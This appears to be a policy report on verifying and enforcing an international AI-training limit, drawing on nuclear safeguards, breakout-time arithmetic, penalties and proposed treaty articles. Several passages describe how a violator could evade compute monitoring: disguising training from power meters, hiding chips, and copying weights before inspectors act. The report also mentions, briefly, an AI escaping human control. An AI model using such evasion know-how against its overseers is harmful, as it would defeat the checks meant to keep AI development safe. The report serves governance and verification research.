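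Ordinary paperwork reveals some of this traffic. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the mismatch as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In December 2026 the US Justice Department accused a Chinese executive of diverting servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege the people involved deceived American inspectors. No court has yet ruled on these charges. If they are true, inspectors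 need to confirm each chip's identity, not just count equipment.

Violations of export controls are in one respect harder to detect than violations of an agreement would be, because reselling restricted chips is legal in China and the Chinese government has no reason to help the United States find them. Under an agreement, both governments would have promised to help, though that promise would mean little if the government itself were the violator. The smuggling also shows that investigators often discover a diversion only after the chips are gone. If an agreement were signed now, at least one side would not know where hundreds of thousands of chips were.

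That stock would matter less over time if inspectors tracked every new chip. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so today's missing chips will soon be a small share of the total. But they would remain dangerous under a fixed limit such as 10^24 FLOP, because the limit doesn't rise with the world's supply of computing power.

### Forbidden training on declared chips

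Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to work out what the chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. They consider the layers largely independent and think each could eventually be enough to verify compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
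|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Records of what each chip ran | States may distrust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data that the chips exchange, for comparison with declared work | Unsolved technical problems; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared jobs account for the site's total activity | Needs computers that both sides trust, to re-run some of the jobs |
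| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, reports from informants | Uncertain success, and other states can't easily check the findings |

Combining the layers could make up for the weakness of each. If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and the layers were independent, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. In practice their failures would tend to coincide, since a government that can keep its engineers quiet is probably also good at resisting foreign intelligence.

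In the technical layers, inspectors calculate how much computing a site could have done, subtract the work they have confirmed, and check whether the remainder is big enough for a forbidden run. How precise they must be depends heavily on the limit. In a month, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 2.6×10^26 FLOP. If inspectors confirmed 99% of that, the unexplained 1% would be 2.6×10^24 FLOP, more than twice the draft treaty's limit. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the same gap would hardly matter, because it would be only about 0.3% of the limit.

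Inspectors could narrow the gap by looking directly for signs of training. During training, chips alternate about once a second between intense computation and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm through an electricity meter outside the operator's control. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs that made no attempt to hide, with a 1% false alarm rate in five-minute readings. Against the most effective disguise tested, it still caught at least 87% of runs over a day. In small-scale tests, a developer using that disguise needed roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same result.

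This result is better than many expected. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to identify what a determined state was running from its power use. But Kimpson and colleagues tested their method on simulated data centres rather than real ones, and other machines whose power use has a similar rhythm can trigger it. They report the 87% figure at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If inspectors applied that test daily to 100 compliant data centres, they would get about 36 false alarms a year, each of which could be mistaken for a violation serious enough to end the agreement. A meter reading is therefore best used as a reason to check records or carry out an inspection before deciding whether there was a violation.

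Kimpson and colleagues summarise work by two other groups that got similar results with more intrusive instruments. A probe on a chip's power cable separated training from other work with 97% accuracy. Software counters on the chip achieved 98%, but their accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when researchers disguised the hardest cases.

Baker and colleagues think states could now set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with relatively little preparation, but a violator could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. States can already verify that they are pooling resources for a shared project, because joint institutions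 give their members plenty of information.

Hardware causes most of the delay. Some leading chips already have features for proving what code they ran, but designing new security features into AI chips and replacing enough of the old ones would take several years. Nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Separate devices attached to the network are more promising, because states could build them with older, simpler technology and examine them together. Harack and colleagues think this might take as little as several months of focused work, although nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive it would be to install such devices everywhere. Either approach would need a neutral data centre where both sides could check sensitive material without seeing it.

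Koopmanschap and Barten sound more optimistic than Harack and colleagues, since they expect existing methods to be enough to control declared chips. The two groups differ mainly in what they assume states will tolerate. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that militaries and intelligence agencies use the chips for work they want to keep secret. Koopmanschap and Barten set such political objections aside and rely on continuous physical access, with shutdown as the last resort. States could verify a training ban on declared chips today if they accepted those terms, but they need the new technology to verify one without them.

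*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that most proposed hardware controls target training, and that training may become harder to tell apart from inference. Inspectors would then struggle to enforce a rule that allows one and forbids the other.

### Forbidden use of a finished model

Rules on deployment are harder to police because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8-bit precision. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The draft treaty would not require a cluster of that size to be declared, even though it could run a model that the treaty's training limit would forbid anyone to build.

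Inspectors would also struggle to tell forbidden use from permitted use. A model that helps someone design a pathogen uses its chips in much the same way as one that helps design a vaccine, so inspectors could not tell them apart with a power meter. They or their software would have to read the requests and answers for every copy of the model. Someone can make another copy in hours, without a factory or shipment that anyone could notice.

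Keeping the weights in a few closely monitored data centres, as MIRI suggests, is sensible for future models, but it comes too late for weights that developers have already published. It also requires very good security, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* doubts that AI companies could keep their weights from a well-resourced state. The paper also considers chips that would run only models on an approved list. Such chips would need a reliable way to prove which model they were running, and the closest precedent, the software locks on digital media, has a poor record. Older or hidden chips would not have the restriction.

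Large public deployments are easier to check because a company that serves millions of customers needs many chips, and a foreign government can see the product and often try it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares twenty ways to govern inference and finds that commercial platforms already offer many of the necessary tools. It also finds that these tools cover much less when people run models on their own machines or the operator refuses to cooperate. Other states could probably tell if a company sold a forbidden model to the public, but would have little chance of noticing if a ministry used the same model privately.

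Violations involving military use are even harder to detect. Harack and colleagues rate the ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today, and think it would still be limited after five years of effort, because the devices move around and states do not want rivals examining them. The promise by Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI is a commitment of this kind.

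### Forbidden research

A ban on AI research is difficult to check because research can use few chips and can increasingly consist of running existing models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents, which is half the size of the largest cluster that the draft treaty allows to go undeclared. The experiments used about 10^21 FLOP, well below the treaty's reporting threshold. According to the paper, no known method could reliably find every cluster of that size.

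A covert project would still face obstacles. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. If inspectors reviewed the code of training runs on monitored chips, they could look for unfamiliar methods and prevent the project from using its discoveries there, though it could still use them on hidden chips.

People may be easier to find than computers. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and the paper rates whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as the most promising of its 28 methods for exposing a secret project. Rewarding whistleblowers has precedents, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. For known AI companies, the paper favors automated review of their code and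 of what their models are doing, with human inspectors looking only at suspicious cases.

Monitoring people could become less useful as AI systems improve. Any engineer in a secret laboratory might reveal its existence, but once models can do the research themselves, a violator would need little more than chips and a copy of the weights. Governments could monitor AI systems more intrusively than they could monitor human researchers, but only on chips they knew about. An agreement that came into force after that point would therefore depend even more on finding hidden data centres, which the paper already considers the hardest part of the problem.

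## How quickly must a violation be found and answered?

Finding a violation prevents harm only if other states still have time to stop it. Before the violator finishes, someone must notice a sign of cheating (detection), work out what happened and who was responsible (attribution), agree on what to do (decision) and do it (response). An agreement can stop a violation only if:

detection + attribution + decision + response < time the violation takes

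The right side is the breakout time, which runs from the start of the forbidden project to the forbidden result. Arms control specialists call detection "timely warning" when it comes early enough to leave time for the other three steps.

All four steps count towards the delay L in the repeated game described earlier, and any of them can be slow. A data centre may be in one country, belong to a company from another and serve a customer in a third, so inspectors who discover a forbidden run may not know which government to confront. Daley lists runs spread over several firms or jurisdictions as an attribution problem, separate from finding a hidden cluster. Decisions can take even longer. The argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted for years. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites a 1989 US government assessment, written for the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, that already treated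 collecting information, judging how much the cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks.

### Timely warning in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have worked with explicit time goals since the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. It first defines how much material matters. This "significant quantity" is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The agency then estimates the conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. Its 2001 *Safeguards Glossary* sets time goals for detecting a diversion that roughly follow these conversion times.

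| Diverted material | Time to make finished bomb parts | Goal for detecting the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA's detection-time goals determine how often inspectors visit. They assume, pessimistically, that the state has already built the secret workshops it needs, rehearsed with substitute materials and assembled the rest of the bomb. The agency may accept longer detection times in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. Its 2022 glossary keeps the same conversion times but describes detection time as an estimate for planning inspections, whereas the older edition called it a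 maximum.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, considers the shortest conversion time realistic, because Los Alamos needed nine days or less in 1945 to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. That makes the one-month goal hard to defend, because a state could finish the parts before the inspectors' next visit. The goal also allows time only for detection. Even a month would be too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or for the agency's staff to write a report and its governing board to take the matter to the UN Security Council.

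The agency has not always met its goals either. In 2000, the agency fully met its timeliness goals for plutonium and highly enriched uranium at 85% of the relevant facilities, according to FDD (2017), an American think tank. Cochran attributes infrequent inspections to limited resources and resistance from member countries.

If responding to a violation takes longer than committing it, faster inspections cannot solve the problem, and negotiators have to make the violation slower. They did this in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under a 2013 interim agreement, Iran would have needed two to three months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *Section 3*. The 2015 deal aimed to keep that time above 12 months for more than a decade. It limited Iran to about 6,100 installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, down from more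 than 19,000, and capped its stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kg.

The 12 months covered only the time needed to produce the uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, Iran would have needed at least several more months to build a weapon, though it could have hidden that work more easily. American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to use secret facilities than declared ones, a route some call "sneak-out". A longer breakout time at declared sites doesn't protect against that, so the deal also gave inspectors access to undeclared sites.

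The extra time lasted only as long as the limits did. The United States left the deal in 2018, and the Arms Control Association (2021) put the breakout time at three to four months by December 2020. Iran declared the deal terminated in October 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

### How long does a forbidden training run take?

The breakout time for AI depends on how fast chips work in practice. The run times given earlier assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed. At 16-bit precision and about 40% of peak, an H100 performs roughly 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, and each run takes about two and a half times as long:

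seconds = FLOP in the run / (number of chips × 4×10^14)

Together, 10,000 chips perform 4×10^18 FLOP per second, so they reach 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years |
| 16 | 5 years | About 500 years |

A violator who can train efficiently at 8-bit precision would need only 40% of these times, so a cautious inspector would plan for less.

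A monthly inspection might be enough for a store of plutonium, but it would be almost useless at a site with 10,000 chips, because the operator could complete ten runs of 10^24 FLOP between visits. For large clusters, warning has to come either when someone gathers the chips or during the run.

Gathering the chips usually takes much longer than using them. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre built so far took about four months, and that the fastest schedule for a gigawatt site is 12 months. Nuclear weapons follow a similar pattern. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of a crude plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. The plant would take four to six months to build and would produce its first 10 kg, enough for about two bombs, roughly a week after starting up. Other states would therefore have months to notice the plant being built, but only days after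 it started up before it produced that much plutonium.

The operator of a declared data centre, however, has already gathered its chips legally, so warning has to come from continuous monitoring. The power-meter software that Kimpson and colleagues tested needed a day of readings to catch most of the best-disguised runs. That would be too late for a seven-hour run on 100,000 chips, but soon enough for a three-day run if somebody could cut the power within the remaining two days. At declared data centres, an agreement with a low limit would therefore have to rely on approval before each run, or on hardware that cannot start a large run without permission.

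### Why is it worse to find the model after training?

The other parties can stop a training run by cutting the power, but only until it is complete. After that, the operator can copy the weights. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry DeepSeek-V3's 671 gigabytes of weights in nine minutes. Closing the data centre after the weights had been copied would not remove the model, and no inspector could prove that every copy was gone. A system that detects the run only at this stage "provides information, not a warning", as Daley puts it.

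Plutonium is easier to recover than an AI model because it exists in a fixed quantity. Inspectors can weigh it, a state can surrender it, and each bomb uses some of it up. Someone who surrenders one copy of a model loses nothing if they have another.

Late detection still has some value, although the violator keeps its model. Other states can prepare for what the model can do, penalise the violator, and try to remove the chips it would need to run many copies or train a successor. These measures limit the harm and may deter future violators.

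Even interrupting a training run may not end it, because developers regularly save partly trained versions of a model, called checkpoints. If inspectors stopped a run of 10^24 FLOP at 80%, a violator with a saved checkpoint and 1,000 hidden chips could finish it in about six days. Inspectors would therefore need to secure the checkpoints as well as stop the chips.

### What is the chance of acting in time?

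A secret project usually takes longer than its final training run, because the violator also has to obtain chips and prepare the site. Suppose the whole project takes T months, and other states need R months after detecting the violation to attribute it, decide and respond. They can stop the project only if they detect it within the first T − R months.

Suppose that the chance of detection is the same in every month and that detection takes D months on average. The probability that nobody has noticed after t months is then e^(−t/D), so the probability of acting in time is:

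1 − e^(−(T − R)/D)

If R is longer than T, the probability is zero. The table shows the results for slow detection, which takes 12 months on average, and for fast detection, which takes three.

| Length of project | D = 12, R = 1 | D = 12, R = 4 | D = 3, R = 1 | D = 3, R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 34% | 15% | 81% | 49% |
| 12 months | 60% | 49% | 97% | 93% |
| 24 months | 85% | 81% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

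A slow response matters most when the project is short. If detection takes 12 months on average, responding in four months instead of one lowers the chance of stopping a two-year project only from 85% to 81%, but it more than halves the chance of stopping a six-month one. For the six-month project, responding in one month instead of four helps as much as cutting the average detection time to about five months. Governments may find it easier to respond faster, since they can agree in advance on what counts as evidence and who decides, but they can't simply order intelligence agencies to detect violations more than twice as fast.

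A one-month response is too slow for a month-long run in an existing data centre, however good the detectors are. Even an 85% chance of stopping a project might not deter a state that expects a lasting advantage from success. In the earlier example, cheating became worthwhile once the chance of a breakout passed 11% with a one-year detection time, or 22% with instant detection. The 15% chance that the project isn't stopped falls between those two thresholds.

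The formula assumes a constant chance of detection, which is unrealistic. A project is probably easier to notice while its organisers are buying chips and installing cooling equipment than once the site is running. Some projects may leave no recognisable trace. If a quarter of all projects leave none, faster detection of the others could never raise the overall chance of detection above 75%. Nobody has measured D for secret AI projects, so the percentages are useful for comparing policies but not for predicting how an agreement would perform.

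### Are the draft treaty's deadlines short enough?

Scher and colleagues write deadlines into their draft to speed up the response. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council orders a challenge inspection, the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and inspect anyone or any vehicle leaving it. The draft also suggests that verification teams be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an international airport.

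The draft adapts these procedures from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to 10 days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues halved that to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five may be too long.

The deadlines would work reasonably well against a month-long run. Suppose 100,000 chips are working towards 10^26 FLOP and another state complains after a week. If the accused government takes its five days, the Council two and the host one, inspectors arrive on day 15, with about half the run left. If the government had 10 days to explain, as under the chemical convention, they would arrive on day 20.

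The draft's procedures would be too slow to stop a large site from breaking its limit. If another state complained the moment 10,000 chips began a run of 10^24 FLOP, the run would finish two days before the explanation was due. A state could save time by requesting an inspection immediately, but the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, and either member could delay that decision by asking for more evidence.

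Searching vehicles would not stop an operator from sending the weights over the internet either. The inspection procedure would need a way to cut or monitor the site's network connection as soon as another party asked for access.

### Can an agreement make violations slower?

The Iran deal suggests limiting what sites can do at short notice if they can finish a forbidden training run before anyone can respond. The draft treaty would allow its technical body to restrict the connections between chips, so that a data centre could run existing models but not efficiently train large ones. An operator would have to replace the network equipment before starting a forbidden run. If the replacement took two weeks, the breakout time for 10,000 chips would rise from 3 days to 17, and cameras inside the site could record the work.

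The draft also allows limits on annual chip production, to prevent a stockpile that would shorten the time to a breakout. Scher and colleagues consider having states destroy existing AI chips and dismantle the factories and supply chain. They write that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed, but they reject the idea because people would lose the benefits of today's AI, and because they expect monitoring and determined enforcement to be enough.

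A state could also break out by leaving the agreement openly. The draft requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a departing state would have to surrender or disable its large clusters during that time. But a long notice period can harm a state that has complied. In Finke's example, a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up with the leading members, which might then need to leave quickly to stay ahead. Four months' notice, about the fastest construction time so far, would be shorter than in most treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study Finke cites. Neither notice period would protect other members from a state that ignored it, so they would still have to monitor the chips until the last day.

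### How does progress in AI shorten the time available?

The training times above are for a fixed number of FLOP. What other states fear is a capability, and the FLOP needed to reach a given capability keep falling. With the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the time after y years is:

time today / 3^y

If 1,000 chips take a month to train a model today, in one year they would take about 10 days, and in two years, three days. A violator could instead use fewer chips and still finish in a month. In just under four years, 16 chips would be enough, and the draft treaty does not require anyone to declare a cluster of that size.

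That estimate dates from 2024 and is an average, and a single invention can produce a much larger jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. An agreement that adjusts its limits once a year would have little protection against another such jump.

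More recently, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed this to reasoning models, which compute for longer before answering.

Negotiators would be unwise to assume that algorithmic efficiency still triples each year, although this result doesn't provide a new yearly rate. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, then in less than two years 16 chips could do what 1,000 can do today.

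Growth in the number of chips causes a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leading country that stays paused until it has detected a rival's secret progress and restarted its own work, or until the agreed pause ends, whichever comes first. The country keeps its lead only if this period is shorter than the rival's catch-up time and the country then advances at least as fast as the rival. But the rival can keep adding chips while respecting the pause.

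Suppose, for example, that the rival's present chips would let it catch up in 12 months, and that its stock of chips doubles each year. A year later, it would need only six months. If detection and response together took eight months, the leader would be safe at first but not a year later. The paper therefore recommends that a longer agreement have response standards that change over time, an earlier scheduled restart or additional safeguards.

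The draft treaty tries to slow algorithmic progress by banning much of the research behind it. If progress still continued at threefold a year, the limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 3.7×10^22 FLOP within three years to keep prohibiting the same capabilities. The Director-General could use emergency powers to lower the limit quickly. But each reduction would allow a smaller cluster to violate it, and could push the search for hidden chips past what Koopmanschap and Barten call its "enforcement breaking point", the point at which it stops working.

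### What does haste cost?

Shorter deadlines leave less time to check whether an alarm is real. The IAEA usually designs its accounting tests so that they wrongly indicate missing material no more than 5% of the time. When it wants a high chance of detection, it aims for 90%.

Suppose inspectors applied a test with these error rates every month to 100 data centres, and one centre cheated during one month of the year. They would expect about 60 false alarms and at most one true alarm. They could reduce the false alarms by requiring two or three independent tests to agree.

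| Tests that must agree | Chance of catching the violation | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 81% | 3 | 21% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.15 | 83% |

With three tests, inspectors would get a false alarm about once every seven years but would miss more than a quarter of violations. If each additional test took a week, the second and third would take about half of a month-long run. Real tests would be less independent than assumed in the table, because an unusual but legal job that set off a false alarm on one instrument might do the same on the others.

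Nuclear specialists have long disagreed about this trade-off. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) describes a wide range of views on whether to work on faster or more sensitive detection. It notes that many member states were putting more emphasis on assurance that others were complying than on deterring diversion through early detection. A state can wait for a reliable answer if it mainly wants such assurance, but not if it fears a breakout within days.

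The IAEA investigates alarms in stages rather than treating each one as an accusation. Inspectors first record a mismatch as a discrepancy. If it involves at least a significant quantity of nuclear material, they classify it as a possible anomaly and investigate further. An AI agreement would need similar stages, partly because inspections are limited. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If all 100 data centres were in one country and every alarm led to an inspection, false alarms would use up the allowance in four months.

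Haste is most dangerous if it leads to an attack. The draft allows states to use sabotage or military force as a last resort, and Scher and colleagues hope that short deadlines will persuade them to wait for the Council's ruling. But a government that believes a rival will finish in three days has little reason to wait five days for an explanation. A false alarm could therefore start a conflict.

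How quickly inspectors should act therefore depends on the site. They can spend months checking a suspicious cluster of 16 chips that would need five years to reach the limit, at least until better algorithms shorten that time. At a site with 10,000 chips, they may have to order a temporary halt on the first credible alarm and investigate while the chips are off. If the halt was a mistake, the operator loses some computing time but can restart the job from its last checkpoint.

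## What should happen after a violation is found?

A violator subjected to a temporary halt loses only a few days of computing. If nothing worse follows, a government might decide that cheating is worth trying. The American strategist Fred Iklé made a similar point in a 1961 essay, "After Detection—What?", when negotiators were arguing about how to detect secret tests under a nuclear test ban. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts his argument that even a high chance of detection would not deter a state that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response. Governments therefore had to study how a violator might escape penalties as well as detection.

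Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, listed four possible consequences: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Iklé also considered restoration a weak deterrent, because a violator would gain if it escaped detection and would be no worse off than without the agreement if it was caught.

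### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose cheating is worth G to the violator, and x is the probability that others both detect it and respond. If the response only takes away the gain, the violator can still expect (1 − x)G, so cheating is worthwhile unless x is 100%. To deter it, the response must also impose a loss P, large enough that:

xP > (1 − x)G

If detection is 80% likely and a response is certain to follow, the penalty P has to exceed a quarter of the gain G. If the violator thinks there is only a 50% chance that others will act on what they find, x falls to 40% and P has to exceed 1.5 times G. P has to be higher still if nobody can take the gain away, for example because the violator has copied a model's weights. The condition then becomes xP > G, so at x = 40%, P has to exceed 2.5 times G.

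A penalty has to be credible as well as large, but large penalties can be less credible because they usually hurt the states that impose them. Iklé thought an injured state might hesitate to endanger more promising long-term policies over a violation that had already happened. To deter cheating, it would have to show it was ready for a "double sacrifice": spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

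The penalty should also be proportionate. Governments will hesitate to punish a late declaration if their only penalty is a trade embargo, and if even a small violation brings the maximum penalty, a violator has no reason to stop there. Finally, the penalty should end when compliance resumes, because otherwise the violator gains nothing by complying.

### From closer inspection to sanctions

Article XI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which covers disputes, lets the Executive Council decide that a violation occurred if the accused government's explanation does not settle the matter. The Council can then require more monitoring, restrict the state's AI activities, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include force. The draft doesn't specify which response applies to which violation. A schedule of penalties would make the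 response more predictable, but a government could then look for violations whose benefits outweighed the penalty.

The possible responses differ in who else pays and how easily governments can undo them.

| Response | What the violator loses | Who else pays | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Privacy and some working time | The inspectorate | Easily |
| Loss of shared benefits | Access to joint data centres or research | Partners in the joint work | Easily |
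| Denial of chips and cloud services | Growth in computing power | Chip makers and cloud companies | Yes, unless the state has built its own supply |
| Wider sanctions | Trade, investment, frozen assets | Exporters, importers and banks | Yes, if governments agree to lift them |
| Release of others from their limits | Protection from rivals' AI | Everyone, if the AI is dangerous | Not once someone has trained and copied a model |
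| Force | Chips, buildings, perhaps lives | Both sides, if the conflict spreads | No |

Closer inspection is a suitable response to the violations that Chayes and Chayes attribute to unclear rules and weak administration. It places little burden on an honest state but makes it harder for a dishonest one to keep violating the agreement, so governments can use it while the evidence is still uncertain.

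Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members with benefits such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Other members could withdraw that access from a violator quickly and with little loss to themselves. But the United States and China have their own data centres, so losing access would hardly affect them.

Denying new chips to a state would hurt almost any state that develops AI, but slowly. If its rivals doubled their stock of chips every year, its capacity relative to theirs would halve every year. Meanwhile, it could finish any training run that its existing chips could handle. The smuggling of American chips to China also shows that denial can be incomplete.

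Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had more and better tools, such as sanctions on individual companies involved in weapons programmes. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to shift North Korea's position during its nuclear crisis in the 1990s. But Roberts found few cases in which a determined violator had returned to compliance without regime change.

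One reason was that many treaty members did not feel threatened by a particular violation. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten every country, which could give an agreement on dangerous AI an advantage, but only if governments believed in the threat.

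### Should other states be released from their own limits?

If one state exceeds a training cap, the others could stop observing it too. This threat is fairly credible because it needs no coalition and the injured states would be protecting themselves. But Iklé considered this kind of restoration too weak, and the injured states may not want it. Roberts points out that the United States would not answer a Russian violation of the ban on biological weapons by rebuilding the arsenal it gave up in 1969. A government that accepted a training cap because it feared losing control of AI would face the same problem.

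Article XI does not list release among the Council's measures, and a state that left the agreement would lose its large clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might still have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

The Council might avoid that choice through a limited release, in which the injured state could train a model up to the violator's level once, under inspection. That would reduce the violator's lead but leave two states with a model that the agreement was meant to prevent.

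### When could a state use force?

Article XII of the draft allows any member to take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or "imminently intends" to. The target can be a member, a state outside the agreement or a private group. The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware.

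The draft calls force a last resort and sets several conditions:

- Except in an emergency, the attacker must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must limit harm to civilians wherever practical.
- The attacker may not use it to take territory, change a regime or extract resources.
- The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
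- The Council reviews the action and can apply the measures in Article XI if it was unjustified.

Members also promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action that meets the requirements.

Scher and colleagues argue that states use force against weapons programmes whether or not a treaty mentions it. Their examples include the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They think an explicit threat deters better than an unstated one, and that writing it into the treaty allows negotiators to limit it.

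These restrictions on attacks are better than none, but they depend heavily on the attacker's judgement. The attacker decides whether its evidence is credible and whether the situation is an emergency. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, and an attacker with a seat on the Council could block an unfavourable ruling. Because the draft treats any breach of its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, a government could cite even a small breach as grounds for an attack.

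That leaves room for mistakes and misuse. A state could use an alarm as an excuse to destroy a competitor's data centres. Even an attacker that believes its own evidence may fail to convince others. According to Roberts, the United States apparently failed to persuade critics that a pharmaceutical plant it bombed in Sudan in 1998 had been involved in making weapons.

A state that has promised not to retaliate would also probably break that promise if it were attacked. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so a strike by one on the other's data centres could start a far worse disaster than the one it was meant to prevent. This danger makes the threat of a strike less credible against the two states whose AI programmes matter most.

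The legal basis is doubtful too. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, but the draft stretches this to cover pre-emptive action against AI development. RUSI's *Snapback* (2025), a commentary from a British defence think tank, says even the 2025 strikes on Iran should arguably have gone to the Security Council first, to assess whether they counted as self-defence.

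Force can also make a violation harder to monitor. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that UN inspectors have been unable to verify the status of Iran's enriched uranium since the June 2025 strikes. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. An attacker that bombed a data centre might likewise lose the inspectors' reports, while copies of the model survived elsewhere.

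### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage can restrain states even without an agreement. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to disrupt the project, by cyberattack if possible and by attacking its data centres if necessary.

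The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. But nuclear retaliation can deter even if it comes after the attack, whereas sabotage has to stop the AI project before it succeeds. Rivals therefore need to know how far the project has progressed, and Jason Ross Arnold (2025) objects that this form of deterrence has an "observability problem". Rivals act too late if they underestimate the project, and may attack a state that posed no immediate threat if they overestimate it. A state that expects sabotage also has good reason to hide its chips or spread them out.

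Article XII shares these weaknesses, but the rest of the draft reduces them by setting a numerical limit, letting inspectors investigate suspicions, and giving the accused government a few days to explain itself. Deterrence by sabotage alone has the advantage of covering states that refuse to sign.

### Should chips switch themselves off?

Governments could make a penalty more credible by building it into hardware. Scher and colleagues mention two ways to do this if a state leaves the agreement. In one, American and Chinese officials install switches that can permanently shut down each other's data centres. In the other, manufacturers build new chips with locks that need continuing approval from several governments. If a state broke its promises, the others would withhold approval and its chips would stop working. The draft adopts neither idea.

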